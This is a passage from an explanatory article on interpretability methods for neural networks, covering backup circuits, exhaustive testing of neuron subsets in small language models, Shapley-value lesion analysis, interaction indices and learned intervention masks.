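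They ranked the connections with EAP-IG and took the smallest top-ranked set that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. That set contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. They then deleted the whole set and repeated the search on the remaining connections. The best new circuit recovered less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best new circuit recovered at most 5.6%.

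Punzo and colleagues conclude that there is no strong, compact backup. They don't rule out a backup spread over many more connections, or one that a different dataset or measure would reveal.

An earlier test in the same study suggested this result. Corrupting only the top 20 connections reduced the recovered difference to less than 10% in all four models. If a backup had taken over, the behaviour would have survived, as it does when GPT-2's name-movers are removed. Searching for backups is most useful when removing a set of components does surprisingly little damage.

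The result may also be better evidence about the start of the circuit than about its later parts. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP, and the researchers think this MLP prepares information about the verb for later layers. Cutting that connection could disable both the later components and any backups they have. Similarly, removing the early heads that GPT-2's name-movers depend on could deprive the backups of the information they need. To find out whether the later animacy components have backups, a researcher would have to leave the early connections intact and remove only the later ones.

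## Twelve neurons, 4,096 subsets: how much of a group is needed

Backup heads can make an important group look unimportant. If removing a group changes a model's answer, the group matters, but perhaps only because of a few of its members. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire gave the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", the villain. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was then 0.24, compared with 0.91 after Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

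Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, notes that Goodfire doesn't report how it chose the number 18 for this demonstration, what it replaced the activations with, or what happens when only some of the neurons are missing. Four of them might have been enough, or a different four might have worked as well.

The neurons came from an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each internal part of the model contributed to an output. Researchers can group the neurons in such a graph by concept. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that carry out single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's output by steering them. But many neurons don't fit into any group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated method grouped only 21.6% of the neurons in 100 graphs about state capitals. On a prompt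 about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the method found no group for Vermont, the step between the city and the answer.

Yavuz studied the size of such groups by choosing 12 neurons for each question and testing all 4,096 subsets. The single-author preprint covers 10 to 20 questions per study and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons, so the work can't confirm or refute Goodfire's result.

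### How Yavuz chose and tested the neurons

The neurons are inner units of the MLPs, and Yavuz changed them only at the last token of the prompt. The output score is again the margin in raw scores, here between the correct answer and a chosen alternative. Yavuz reports effects as the share of the clean margin that an intervention removes, so lowering the margin from 4 to 1 is an effect of 75%. An effect above 100% means the alternative scores higher than the correct answer, which counts as a flip.

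Six of the 12 neurons had the largest measured effects when changed alone. The other six had the next-highest effects as estimated from the output's sensitivity to each neuron. Yavuz added them so that the group would include some neurons that are weak by themselves. Both criteria rank neurons by their individual effects, so the group can still miss neurons that matter only in combination, including dormant backups.

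### Neurons that hardly change between questions

In the first study, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin compares the two letters. Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

The sum of the neurons' individual effects explained 99% of the variation among the subsets. Rephrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking of the subsets, and zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on every question, even after Yavuz swapped the two options.

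The result was very different when Yavuz used other replacement values:

| Replacement for the 12 neurons | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 27% |
| Values from questions with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from questions with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Averages over other capital questions | 0% |

Each of these neurons has nearly the same activation on every question. The median size of an activation is 2.53, and the median distance from the neuron's average on the other questions is 0.12. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, replacing the activations with values from another question should have about a twentieth of the effect of replacing them with zeros, or roughly 1% of the margin.

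The model therefore depends on these neurons being active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about the particular question. They don't even seem to carry information about which letter is correct. They may help with something all the questions share, such as answering with a letter.

Comparing against random neurons can't reveal this problem, because it only shows that changing an arbitrary set of 12 neurons isn't enough to lower the margin. A neuron that supplies the same signal on every question will pass that comparison as easily as one that responds to Paris. Success on new questions doesn't rule out the problem either, since the constant signal is present there too. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another question keeps the shared signal and changes only what differs between questions. Yavuz calls this a content-matched control and recommends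 reporting it alongside the random one.

Zeros can also have the opposite fault. For the Spanish gender neurons, zeroing did almost nothing and shifting the activations did a great deal.

### Replacement values that belong together

Using average values would have avoided the false alarm in the capital-city study, because they preserve the constant signal. But they can put a group of neurons into a state that the model never enters, as with the two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle.

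Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and its centre at zero. Neurons A and B have activations of 1 and 0 on the original prompt, and 0 and 1 on another prompt:

| Neurons changed | Replacement | New values of A and B | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Averages | 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | The other prompt | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A | The other prompt | 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | The other prompt | 1, 1 | 1.41 |

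Only copying both values from the same prompt keeps the pair on the circle. If a later component responds to the distance from the centre, the other three interventions will disturb that component. The researcher will then measure an effect that may be unrelated to what the position on the circle represents.

Testing every subset can't avoid this, because if two of the 12 neurons form such a pair, half of the 4,096 subsets contain exactly one of them. Nothing suggests that Yavuz's groups include a pair like this, but unusual combinations are a drawback of splitting a group to see which parts matter.

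### From Scar to Simba in smaller models

Yavuz's other study uses questions closer to Goodfire's riddle. Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" takes two steps, identifying the main character as Simba and recalling that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, Simba, the bridge. Three models answered nearly all the single steps in 20 such questions, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions where it answered both steps and the combined question correctly, with a clean margin of at least 1.

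When the models get a combined question wrong, they usually answer with the bridge. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set may answer "Denmark". An intervention that merely disrupts the second step could therefore change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", even if the neurons have no particular connection to *The Lion King*.

Instead of removing neurons, Yavuz patched them with their activations from the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". This usually changed the answer:

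| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips with the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answers that start with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flips with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, Qwen answered "France" instead of "Paris". Some answers changed only partly. When asked which country contains the city where the Beatles formed, Qwen answered "Liverpool, England", which starts with the bridge but still includes the correct answer.

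Patching raised the bridge's raw score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7, so it moved the model towards Simba as well as away from Scar. But part of the effect doesn't depend on using the matching bridge. When Yavuz took the replacement values from a different two-step question, the margin still fell by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model, compared with 152% to 189% for the matching values.

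About half of the typical effect is therefore general disruption, although the estimates are imprecise. For Qwen, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the mismatched values runs from 2% to 140%. Unlike the neurons in the capital-city study, these neurons respond to the content of a question, but Yavuz doesn't claim that they represent only the bridge.

### Minimal sets and disjoint sets

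To find out how much of a group is needed, Yavuz looked for minimal sets. Here, a minimal set flips the answer, but none of the smaller sets inside it does. It need not be the smallest set that flips the answer. Suppose neurons A, B, C and D lower the margin by 5, 3, 2 and 2 points, and their effects add up:

| Clean margin | Minimal sets | Two with no neuron in common? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | {A}, {B, C}, {B, D} | Yes: {A} and {B, C}, for example |
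| 6.5 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C, D} | No |

At a margin of 4.5, the group contains disjoint sets (sets with no members in common) that can each flip the answer, so no single neuron is indispensable for the flip. Yavuz found many examples of this:

| Model | Neurons in the smallest flipping set: median (range) | Questions with disjoint flipping sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 (1 to 6) | 3 of 10 |
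| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 (1 to 8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2 (1 to 7) | 7 of 8 |

A single neuron was enough in eight of these 28 cases. The *Lion King* question needed four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma, which is more than most. Yavuz checked four of Qwen's four-neuron sets by letting the model write its answer. The model wrote "Simba" each time, and all four sets contained the same two neurons. The disjoint sets passed the margin test, but Yavuz did not check their written answers.

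Disjoint sets were more common when the model was less confident. They appeared in 13 of the 15 cases with a clean margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this exploratory, having chosen the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen. The questions with large margins may also differ in other ways.

Arithmetic explains part of the link. If the effects are positive and additive, two disjoint sets can each exceed the margin only if the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin. In the invented example, the total effect is 12, which is more than twice the margin of 4.5 but less than twice the margin of 6.5. The neurons and their effects are the same in both rows, so whether a group appears to have alternatives can depend entirely on how far the model was from changing its answer.

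### What the 4,096 tests add to 12 single tests

In the two-step study, a scaled sum of the neurons' individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation among subsets. The effects were mildly subadditive, with subsets typically having about 80% of the effect that the plain sum predicts. Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction large enough for Yavuz to count.

Many tiny interactions could account for this. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, and an average interaction of about −0.4% of the group's full effect would produce the whole shortfall. Yavuz counted only interactions of at least 5%, and used a higher threshold where rounding errors in the calculations were large.

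For these groups, the 12 single-neuron tests would have predicted most of the results for the other subsets. This may not be true of groups chosen in another way, because neurons selected for their individual effects are the most likely to have an effect in single tests. A researcher also can't know that the effects nearly add up without testing at least some of the combinations.

The ranking of subsets carried over almost perfectly to other phrasings of the same question. But when Yavuz patched the same neurons on a different two-step question, using values from that question's own first step, the margin fell by a median of only 9% to 18%. So the selected neurons are not a general mechanism for first steps. A set that maps cities to states, like those of Arora and colleagues, should work for many cities. Many of Yavuz's questions ask for different kinds of facts, which makes them a harsher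 test of whether a set generalizes.

### Two meanings of redundancy

Removing components in every combination has also produced subadditive effects in a model of cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer that treats genes as tokens and was trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells.

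The components were features rather than neurons. They came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to describe activations with a small number of active features. Because the method relies on these trained networks, it is not non-parametric in the sense of the 2022 proposal. Zeroing is easier to justify for these features than for Yavuz's neurons because the features are normally zero, a case Mueller treats as an exception.

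Kendiukhov tested eight triplets, each with features from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of them, all three features relate to the same biological process. The experiment removed the features singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured how features in layer 17 changed. The effect size d is the difference between the average activations before and after removal, divided by their standard deviation. The main result is the ratio

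R = |d(A, B, C)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|),

which is 1 if the effects add up and below 1 if they are subadditive. It averaged 0.59 for features from the same process. The corresponding ratio for pairs was 0.74. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1% were subadditive, 5.8% were additive, and seven were superadditive. Kendiukhov describes this as "zero synergy" in spite of the seven exceptions.

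Kendiukhov interprets the low ratios as redundancy, with the features carrying much the same information. But components that can replace each other, like GPT-2's name-movers and their backups, produce the opposite pattern, a superadditive effect.

When an effect is subadditive, the first removal already causes much of the total effect, and this can happen even if none of the features are copies of each other. Suppose the feature in layer 0 drives the one in layer 5, which drives the one in layer 11, which drives the output. Removing any one of them breaks the chain and lowers the output by one point, and removing all three does the same, so R is 1/3. Since each triplet spans three layers, such chains could explain at least part of the result. Kendiukhov's term fits only in the looser sense that the features' effects overlap.

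If each pair has 74% of its summed effect, pairwise interactions alone would lower the ratio for a triplet to 0.48, because each feature belongs to two pairs (1 − 2 × 0.26). The measured ratio is higher, at 0.59, which suggests that the third-order interaction is slightly positive, though this is a rough calculation from averages. The drop from 0.74 to 0.59 therefore doesn't show that redundancy deepens when a third feature is involved, either.

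The same confusion can arise with Yavuz's disjoint sets. Two sets that can each flip the answer are not backups for each other, because disturbing either one is enough to break the behaviour. The AND and OR pairs from the toy model make the difference clear:

| Pair | Smallest sets whose removal breaks the behaviour | Smallest sets that preserve it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
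| OR | {A, B} | {A} and {B} |

An AND pair has two disjoint sets that can each break the behaviour, and an OR pair has two that can each preserve it. "Two disjoint sets are each sufficient" could describe either pair, so a researcher needs to say whether the sets are sufficient to break the behaviour or to preserve it. Patching slightly complicates the comparison because it also adds information about the bridge.

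### Searching larger groups

At a thousand tests a second, testing every subset of 12 neurons takes about four seconds. Goodfire's 18 neurons would take over four minutes, 30 would take 12 days, and 40 would take 35 years. Researchers can instead sample the subsets, as methods based on Shapley values do, or search for minimal sets directly.

Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) developed a search of this kind for causal models in general in *Searching for Actual Causes*. They use a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of variables is a cause if changing their values prevents the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values, and no smaller part of the set meets this condition.

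Keeping some variables fixed solves the case in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so the test keeps that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw. The bottle then doesn't break, which makes her throw a cause. Gong and colleagues did something similar in GPT-2 when they fixed possible backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The drawback is that the search grows to 531,441 combinations, because each of the 12 neurons can now be changed, fixed or left alone.

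The basic algorithm is a beam search. It builds sets one variable at a time and keeps only the most promising sets of each size. Once a set prevents the outcome, the search stops extending it and skips any larger set that contains it. In the invented example with a margin of 6.5, and without fixing any neurons, a beam of two works as follows:

1. Test the four neurons singly. A and B leave the smallest margins (1.5 and 3.5), so keep them.
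2. Test the five pairs that contain A or B. The three pairs with A flip the answer. {B, C} and {B, D} leave a margin of 1.5, so keep them.
3. Test {B, C, D}, the only remaining extension that doesn't contain a set already found. It flips the answer.

This finds all four minimal sets in ten tests. A beam of one would keep only A after the first step and miss {B, C, D}.

The method requires a yes-or-no test of the outcome, a score for how close a set comes to preventing it, and variables with a limited number of values. Patching can provide all three. The test is whether the answer flips, the score is the remaining margin, and each variable is either the clean or the patched activation. But as with greedy search, the score would not help the method find a pair of perfect substitutes.

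Reyd and colleagues tested the algorithm on small causal models, not on neural networks. Without an informative score, a beam of 16 found exactly the right set of causes in 68% of 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, and a beam of 256 did so in 83%. On larger models of attackers trying to steal a computer's master key, the algorithm often did much worse than a version that also uses the causal graph, by as much as 90 points on a 100-point scale.

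That version may not help much with language models, where a neuron can have thousands of direct causes. It works backwards from the outcome through each variable's direct causes, and the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of causes per variable.

### More than one valid explanation

Testing every subset of 12 neurons can't rule out alternatives elsewhere in the model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this limitation by using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

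They first looked for circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network, then for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. XOR allows several interpretations because "at least one input but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" give the same answers through different steps.

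Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons, then compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the same network perfectly, each in more than one place, so causal tests alone couldn't determine which algorithm the network used or where it was.

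How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a researcher who wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that makes this possible. Someone who thinks understanding requires a single explanation needs stricter criteria.

The problem also occurs in larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks of a language model that both achieve perfect accuracy on the indirect-object task but share only 4.1% of their combined parts. Each is sufficient for the behaviour on its own, like either member of an OR pair, so removing one from the full model might leave the behaviour intact.

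## Shapley values: sharing an effect among neurons removed in random groups

Testing every subset is possible for a dozen neurons but not for thousands. A researcher can instead remove many random groups, record the model's performance each time, and average how much each neuron adds to the neurons that remain. This average is the neuron's Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in the 1950s to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. It can reveal a substitute neuron that removing one neuron at a time would miss, because many of the tests also remove the neuron that the substitute stands in for. But a single number per neuron doesn't show which neurons work together.

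### Averaging over groups

Let V(S) be the model's score when the neurons in S remain and the researcher has removed all the others. (In E(S), by contrast, S is the set that the researcher removes.) The marginal contribution of neuron i to S is V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S), the gain from putting i back. With n neurons, the Shapley value of i is

φ(i) = (1/n) × sum over every S without i of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

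where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of the same size as S that don't include i. The formula averages the marginal contributions within each group size, from zero to n − 1, and then averages the n results.

Suppose a network has three neurons and a score of 10. Neuron A adds 4 points whichever other neurons are present, while B and C add 6 points together but nothing separately. B adds nothing when no other neuron is present. When one other neuron is present, B adds 0 if it is A and 6 if it is C, an average of 3. When both are present, B adds 6. Its Shapley value is therefore (0 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 3. C also gets 3, and A gets 4.

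The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that meets four conditions:

- The values add up to the full network's score minus its score with everything removed.
- Two neurons that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- A neuron that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- If the score is the sum of two other scores, such as those on two sets of prompts, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for the two.

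These are conditions for a fair division of credit. They don't guarantee that the division describes how the network works.

### Sampling random orders

The formula has too many groups to test, so researchers estimate it by removing neurons in random orders:

1. Put all the neurons in a random order and record the intact model's score.
2. Remove the first neuron and record the score again.
3. Remove the second neuron as well, then the third, and so on until none are left.
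4. Credit each neuron with the drop in the score at the moment of its removal.
5. Repeat with new random orders and average each neuron's credits.

In the example, whichever of B and C goes first gets all 6 points. Each goes first in half of the orders, which gives the same value of 3.

Removing XGLM's 25,600 neurons in one random order takes as many interventions per prompt as testing each neuron alone. At a thousand interventions a second, that is 26 seconds. A thousand orders would take about seven hours per prompt, or 59 days for 200 prompts. A member of an OR pair gets either the whole point or nothing in each order, so even after 1,000 orders the estimate of its value could easily be off by 0.03.

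Grouping the neurons first reduces the 59 days to 11 hours, because with 200 groups of 128 neurons, one order takes 200 interventions. But the researcher has to decide which neurons belong together before the experiment, and the result doesn't show which neurons in a group are responsible for its value.

### From brain lesions to image classifiers

The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers learn what a brain region does by studying the effects of damage (lesions). These effects can interact. In the Sprague effect, for example, a second lesion partly or completely restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that even simple neuronal systems require experiments with several lesions at once. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution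 in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which calculates Shapley values from such experiments.

In living animals, researchers can rarely test enough combinations. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) examines how eight pairs of neurons help a worm move towards chemicals that attract it. Earlier experiments covered only 31 of the 256 possible combinations of lesions, so the team trained a regression model on these results to predict the rest, then calculated Shapley values from the predictions. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in results not used to train it.

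Researchers can lesion an artificial network as many times as their computing time allows. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing neuron 0 alone had little effect, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. The loop may restrain the neuron, which would otherwise disturb the rest of the network. When Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, neuron 0 ranked first.

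*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) had already applied the idea to much larger image classifiers. It assigned values to filters, small pattern detectors that a network applies across the whole image. The classifier Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters. Removing the 10 with the highest values lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

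They reduced the computation by looking only for the top 100 filters. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each filter and stops testing a filter once its range lies clearly above or below the 100th-highest estimate. Deciding which filters to keep testing is an example of a multi-armed bandit problem. On SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000.

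A second shortcut saves nearly as much as the first. Once the removals have reduced the score to almost zero, the algorithm gives the remaining filters zero for that order without testing them. Shapley values give every group size equal weight, which is a weakness because a network with most of its parts missing may not work at all. If a network fails once a fifth of its neurons are gone, four-fifths of the weight goes to groups in which no neuron can make a difference.

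Ghorbani and Zou also used Shapley values to repair a model. They scored SqueezeNet's filters by their contribution to recognising gender in a set of faces balanced by race and gender, then removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, while accuracy on the original test images fell only slightly.

### Contributions to every pixel

A Shapley value usually divides a single score, such as accuracy. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended MSA to outputs with many dimensions, such as images. They treat V(S) as the whole output and subtract and average separately for each number in it. If putting a filter back raises one pixel from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers another from 0.4 to 0.2, its marginal contributions to those pixels are 0.3 and −0.2. Averaging over random orders gives a map of the filter's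 contribution to each pixel, which they call a Shapley Mode. The extra dimensions require no extra runs, because each run already produces the whole image.

They applied this to a face-generating network with 1,987 filters. Filters in the first layer affected large features of the face, while those in later layers affected edges and textures. They then grouped filters with similar maps to get candidate regions, and removed each group as a whole. Removing a group linked to brown hair made the person blond, and removing one linked to teeth closed the lips of a smiling face. Removing the groups for both eyes and teeth left an unrealistic dark shape around the eyes.

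Dixit and colleagues found that the training method affects how many neurons small networks rely on to recognise handwritten digits. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons, some with a penalty on large weights (regularisation). Removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced the penalised networks' accuracy to chance, while the others were still 50% accurate.

Their largest test was on the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight subnetworks called experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two per layer for each token. They treated each of the 256 experts as a component and estimated its Shapley value for arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. The 1,000 random orders took just under nine days on one GPU, or about three seconds per removal. Middle layers mattered most for arithmetic but little for recalling capitals, for which the first and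 last layers were more important.

They also tested the arithmetic Shapley values on grade-school maths problems, where the model's accuracy was about 65%. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts reduced it to zero. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked lowered it by only 14%, which the researchers suggest could be due to redundancy. But a low Shapley value is weak evidence of redundancy, because two experts that can substitute for each other would each get half the credit. An expert with a value near zero is more likely to be idle, unless many others can do the same work. Dixit and colleagues also say that individual contributions can't show whether two neurons overlap in function.

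### Why the same value can mean opposite things

An OR pair and an AND pair, each worth one point, show the problem. In an OR pair, the network loses the point when the second neuron goes. In an AND pair, it loses the point when the first one goes. These are the credits for each order of removal:

| Pair | A removed first | B removed first | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
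| AND | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shapley values improve on single tests, which miss the OR pair completely. But a researcher looking for a region needs to know whether removing one neuron is enough to break the behaviour, and the values are the same whether it is or not. Two independent neurons worth half a point each would also have these values.

Shapley values don't distinguish active components from dormant ones either. In Gong and colleagues' test of GPT-2 small, removing the primary name-movers lowered the margin by 0.28, removing the backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing both groups lowered it by 1.30. If we treat each group as one component and leave the other heads intact, the Shapley value of the primary heads is (0.28 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.64, and that of the backups is (0.30 + 1.02) / 2 = 0.66. The backups get slightly more credit, although the primary heads directly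 contribute over four times as much to the margin in the intact model.

### Interaction indices

The remedy is to measure pairs as well as single neurons. For neurons i and j and a group S that includes neither, the interaction in terms of performance is

V(S ∪ {i, j}) − V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S ∪ {j}) + V(S).

The Shapley interaction index averages this over groups S, again giving each group size equal weight. With only two neurons, S is empty, so the index is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND pair and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR pair. For two independent neurons it is zero.

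These signs are the reverse of those for removal effects, where I(A, B) is +1 for an OR pair and −1 for an AND pair. The two neurons in an OR pair add less to performance together than the sum of what each adds alone, but removing both does more damage than the sum of the single removals. A "positive interaction" reported in a study could therefore refer to either kind of pair, depending on whether the study measures performance or damage.

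Averaging over groups also reveals interactions that removing only pairs from the intact model would miss. If any one of neurons A, B and C is enough to produce the behaviour, removing two of them changes nothing. But the interaction index for A and B also covers groups without C. The interaction is −1 without C and 0 with C, so the index is their average, −1/2.

Two components can have a negative index without being substitutes. Kaufman and colleagues found a negative interaction between two pairs of worm neurons, ASE and ASH, for three of four attractants. ASE was the most important pair for reaching the attractants, while ASH made the worm less successful on average. Each pair contributed less when the other was intact, which the researchers interpret as mutual suppression.

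Estimating an index for every pair is impractical in a large model, so newer methods assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for the words of a prompt. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although the positive meaning comes from their combination. SPEX hides carefully chosen sets of words, then works out which combinations caused the changes in output using error-correcting codes, which engineers developed to recover messages from noisy signals. It can handle about 1,000 words or other parts of an input.

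Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They observed that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Decision trees learn this pattern well, so *ProxySPEX* hides random parts of the input, trains a set of trees to predict the model's output, and calculates the interactions from the trees.

They then applied the method to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, studying 96 heads at a time from three neighbouring layers. For each of 5,000 random subsets, they set the outputs of the other heads to zero and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. This took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. They used the trees to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions. In early, middle and late layers, it was more accurate than a model reduced with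 a linear method, which ignores interactions.

Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Part of the interaction may come from the experiment itself. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the layer's remaining heads, so each head's influence depended on how many of its neighbours were missing. The scaling alone would not explain why the interactions grow with depth. The experiment also can't detect interactions between distant layers, because it never removed heads from both an early and a late layer in the same run.

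The assumption about smaller combinations holds for OR and AND pairs, since each neuron already has a value of one half. It fails for an XOR pair, which scores a point only when exactly one of its neurons is present. Each neuron adds a point to the empty group and removes a point when the other neuron is already present, so both neurons have a value of zero. In simulations, Butler and colleagues found that the trees did worse when large combinations mattered but their smaller parts did not.

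### Regression on random ablations

Random removals can also produce a simple score for each component with less compute than Shapley values require. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, removed random groups of components and used linear regression to predict the output from which components were missing. Each run provides information about every component. They used 100,000 runs for an image classifier with 22,720 filters. The same number of runs would cover only 4.4 random orders in the Shapley procedure.

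They tested the predictions on new groups, each containing 5% of the filters. The correlation between predicted and measured outputs was 0.65, compared with 0.34 when they added up the effects of removing filters one at a time. A correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for about 42% of the variation in the measured outputs. The rest could come from interactions between filters, which a linear formula can't represent, or from errors in estimating so many coefficients.

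The size of the random groups also matters. The coefficient of a neuron in an OR pair is the probability that its partner is missing, and in an AND pair it is the probability that its partner is present:

| Share of neurons removed | Coefficient in an OR pair | Coefficient in an AND pair |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron at a time | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing only 5% of the neurons keeps the network closer to its normal state, but substitutes are then almost as hard to detect as when removing one neuron at a time. At 50%, substitutes are detectable but look the same as an AND pair.

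The experiment behind these methods is non-parametric in the sense of the 2022 proposal, because the researcher chooses the removals at random and measures the model's own output before training anything. A regression has trained coefficients, as do Butler and colleagues' trees, but the fitted formula only summarises the results. The measurements remain valid even if the formula is wrong, and researchers can find its errors by testing it on new removals. Kaufman and colleagues' worm study relies more on training, because 225 of its 256 results are predictions.

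Training plays a different role when researchers use the summary to choose what to remove next. Shah and colleagues used their coefficients to find eight filters whose removal lowered accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. Removing the eight filters is a causal test of them, but the researchers selected them with a trained formula, so the search was parametric.

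## Learned masks and subspaces: letting training choose what to change

Shah and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of random removals and then used it to choose eight filters. Other researchers skip the random removals and train the choice directly. An optimiser adjusts which components to change, and by how much, until the model's output changes in the required way. This can take half an hour where an exhaustive search would take years. But it reintroduces trained parameters into the causal test, and Mueller and colleagues had hoped in 2022 to avoid those.

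### Training a mask over neurons

In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) looked for small sets of neurons behind subject-verb agreement and gender bias. They used an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a list of numbers from each word to the next. It had 1,300 neurons, which form about 119 billion sets of up to four. Testing every set at a thousand interventions a second would take almost four years, and the researcher would still have to decide what values to insert.

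They trained both choices at once. Each unit's new activation is

(1 − m) × h + m × b,

where h is its ordinary activation, b is a replacement value and m is its entry in the mask. If m is 0 the unit stays as it is, and if m is 1 it takes the value b. Training adjusts m and b to lower the probability of the verb form that the model prefers, relative to the other form. A limit on the number of non-zero entries keeps the set small, and a penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions elsewhere in the sentence.

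Gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly, so it can't directly train mask entries that must be either 0 or 1. During training, each entry is a random draw from a range between 0 and 1, with extra probability on exactly 0. Training adjusts these probabilities for each unit. At the end, entries with an expected value above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

Fractional mask entries can reveal substitutes that greedy search misses. The OR pair in the toy model outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the sum of the two activations. With b = 0 and both mask entries at 0.2, x is 1.6 and the output is still 1, so small changes to the mask have no effect. With both entries at 0.6, x is 0.8 and the output is 0.8, and raising either entry lowers it further. An optimiser that tries masks like the second one has a gradient to follow, but it isn't guaranteed to try them.

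De Cao and colleagues found that changing an average of only 5 units at the subject flipped the model's choice of verb in 88.8% of the test sentences, and changing 5.7 units flipped its choice between "he" and "she" in 95.8%. When they changed the same units at every word up to the prediction, 3.3 units were enough to flip the verb in 99.3% of sentences and the pronoun in 100%. The test sentences for verb agreement were separate from the training sentences, but used the same 20 nouns and 15 verbs.

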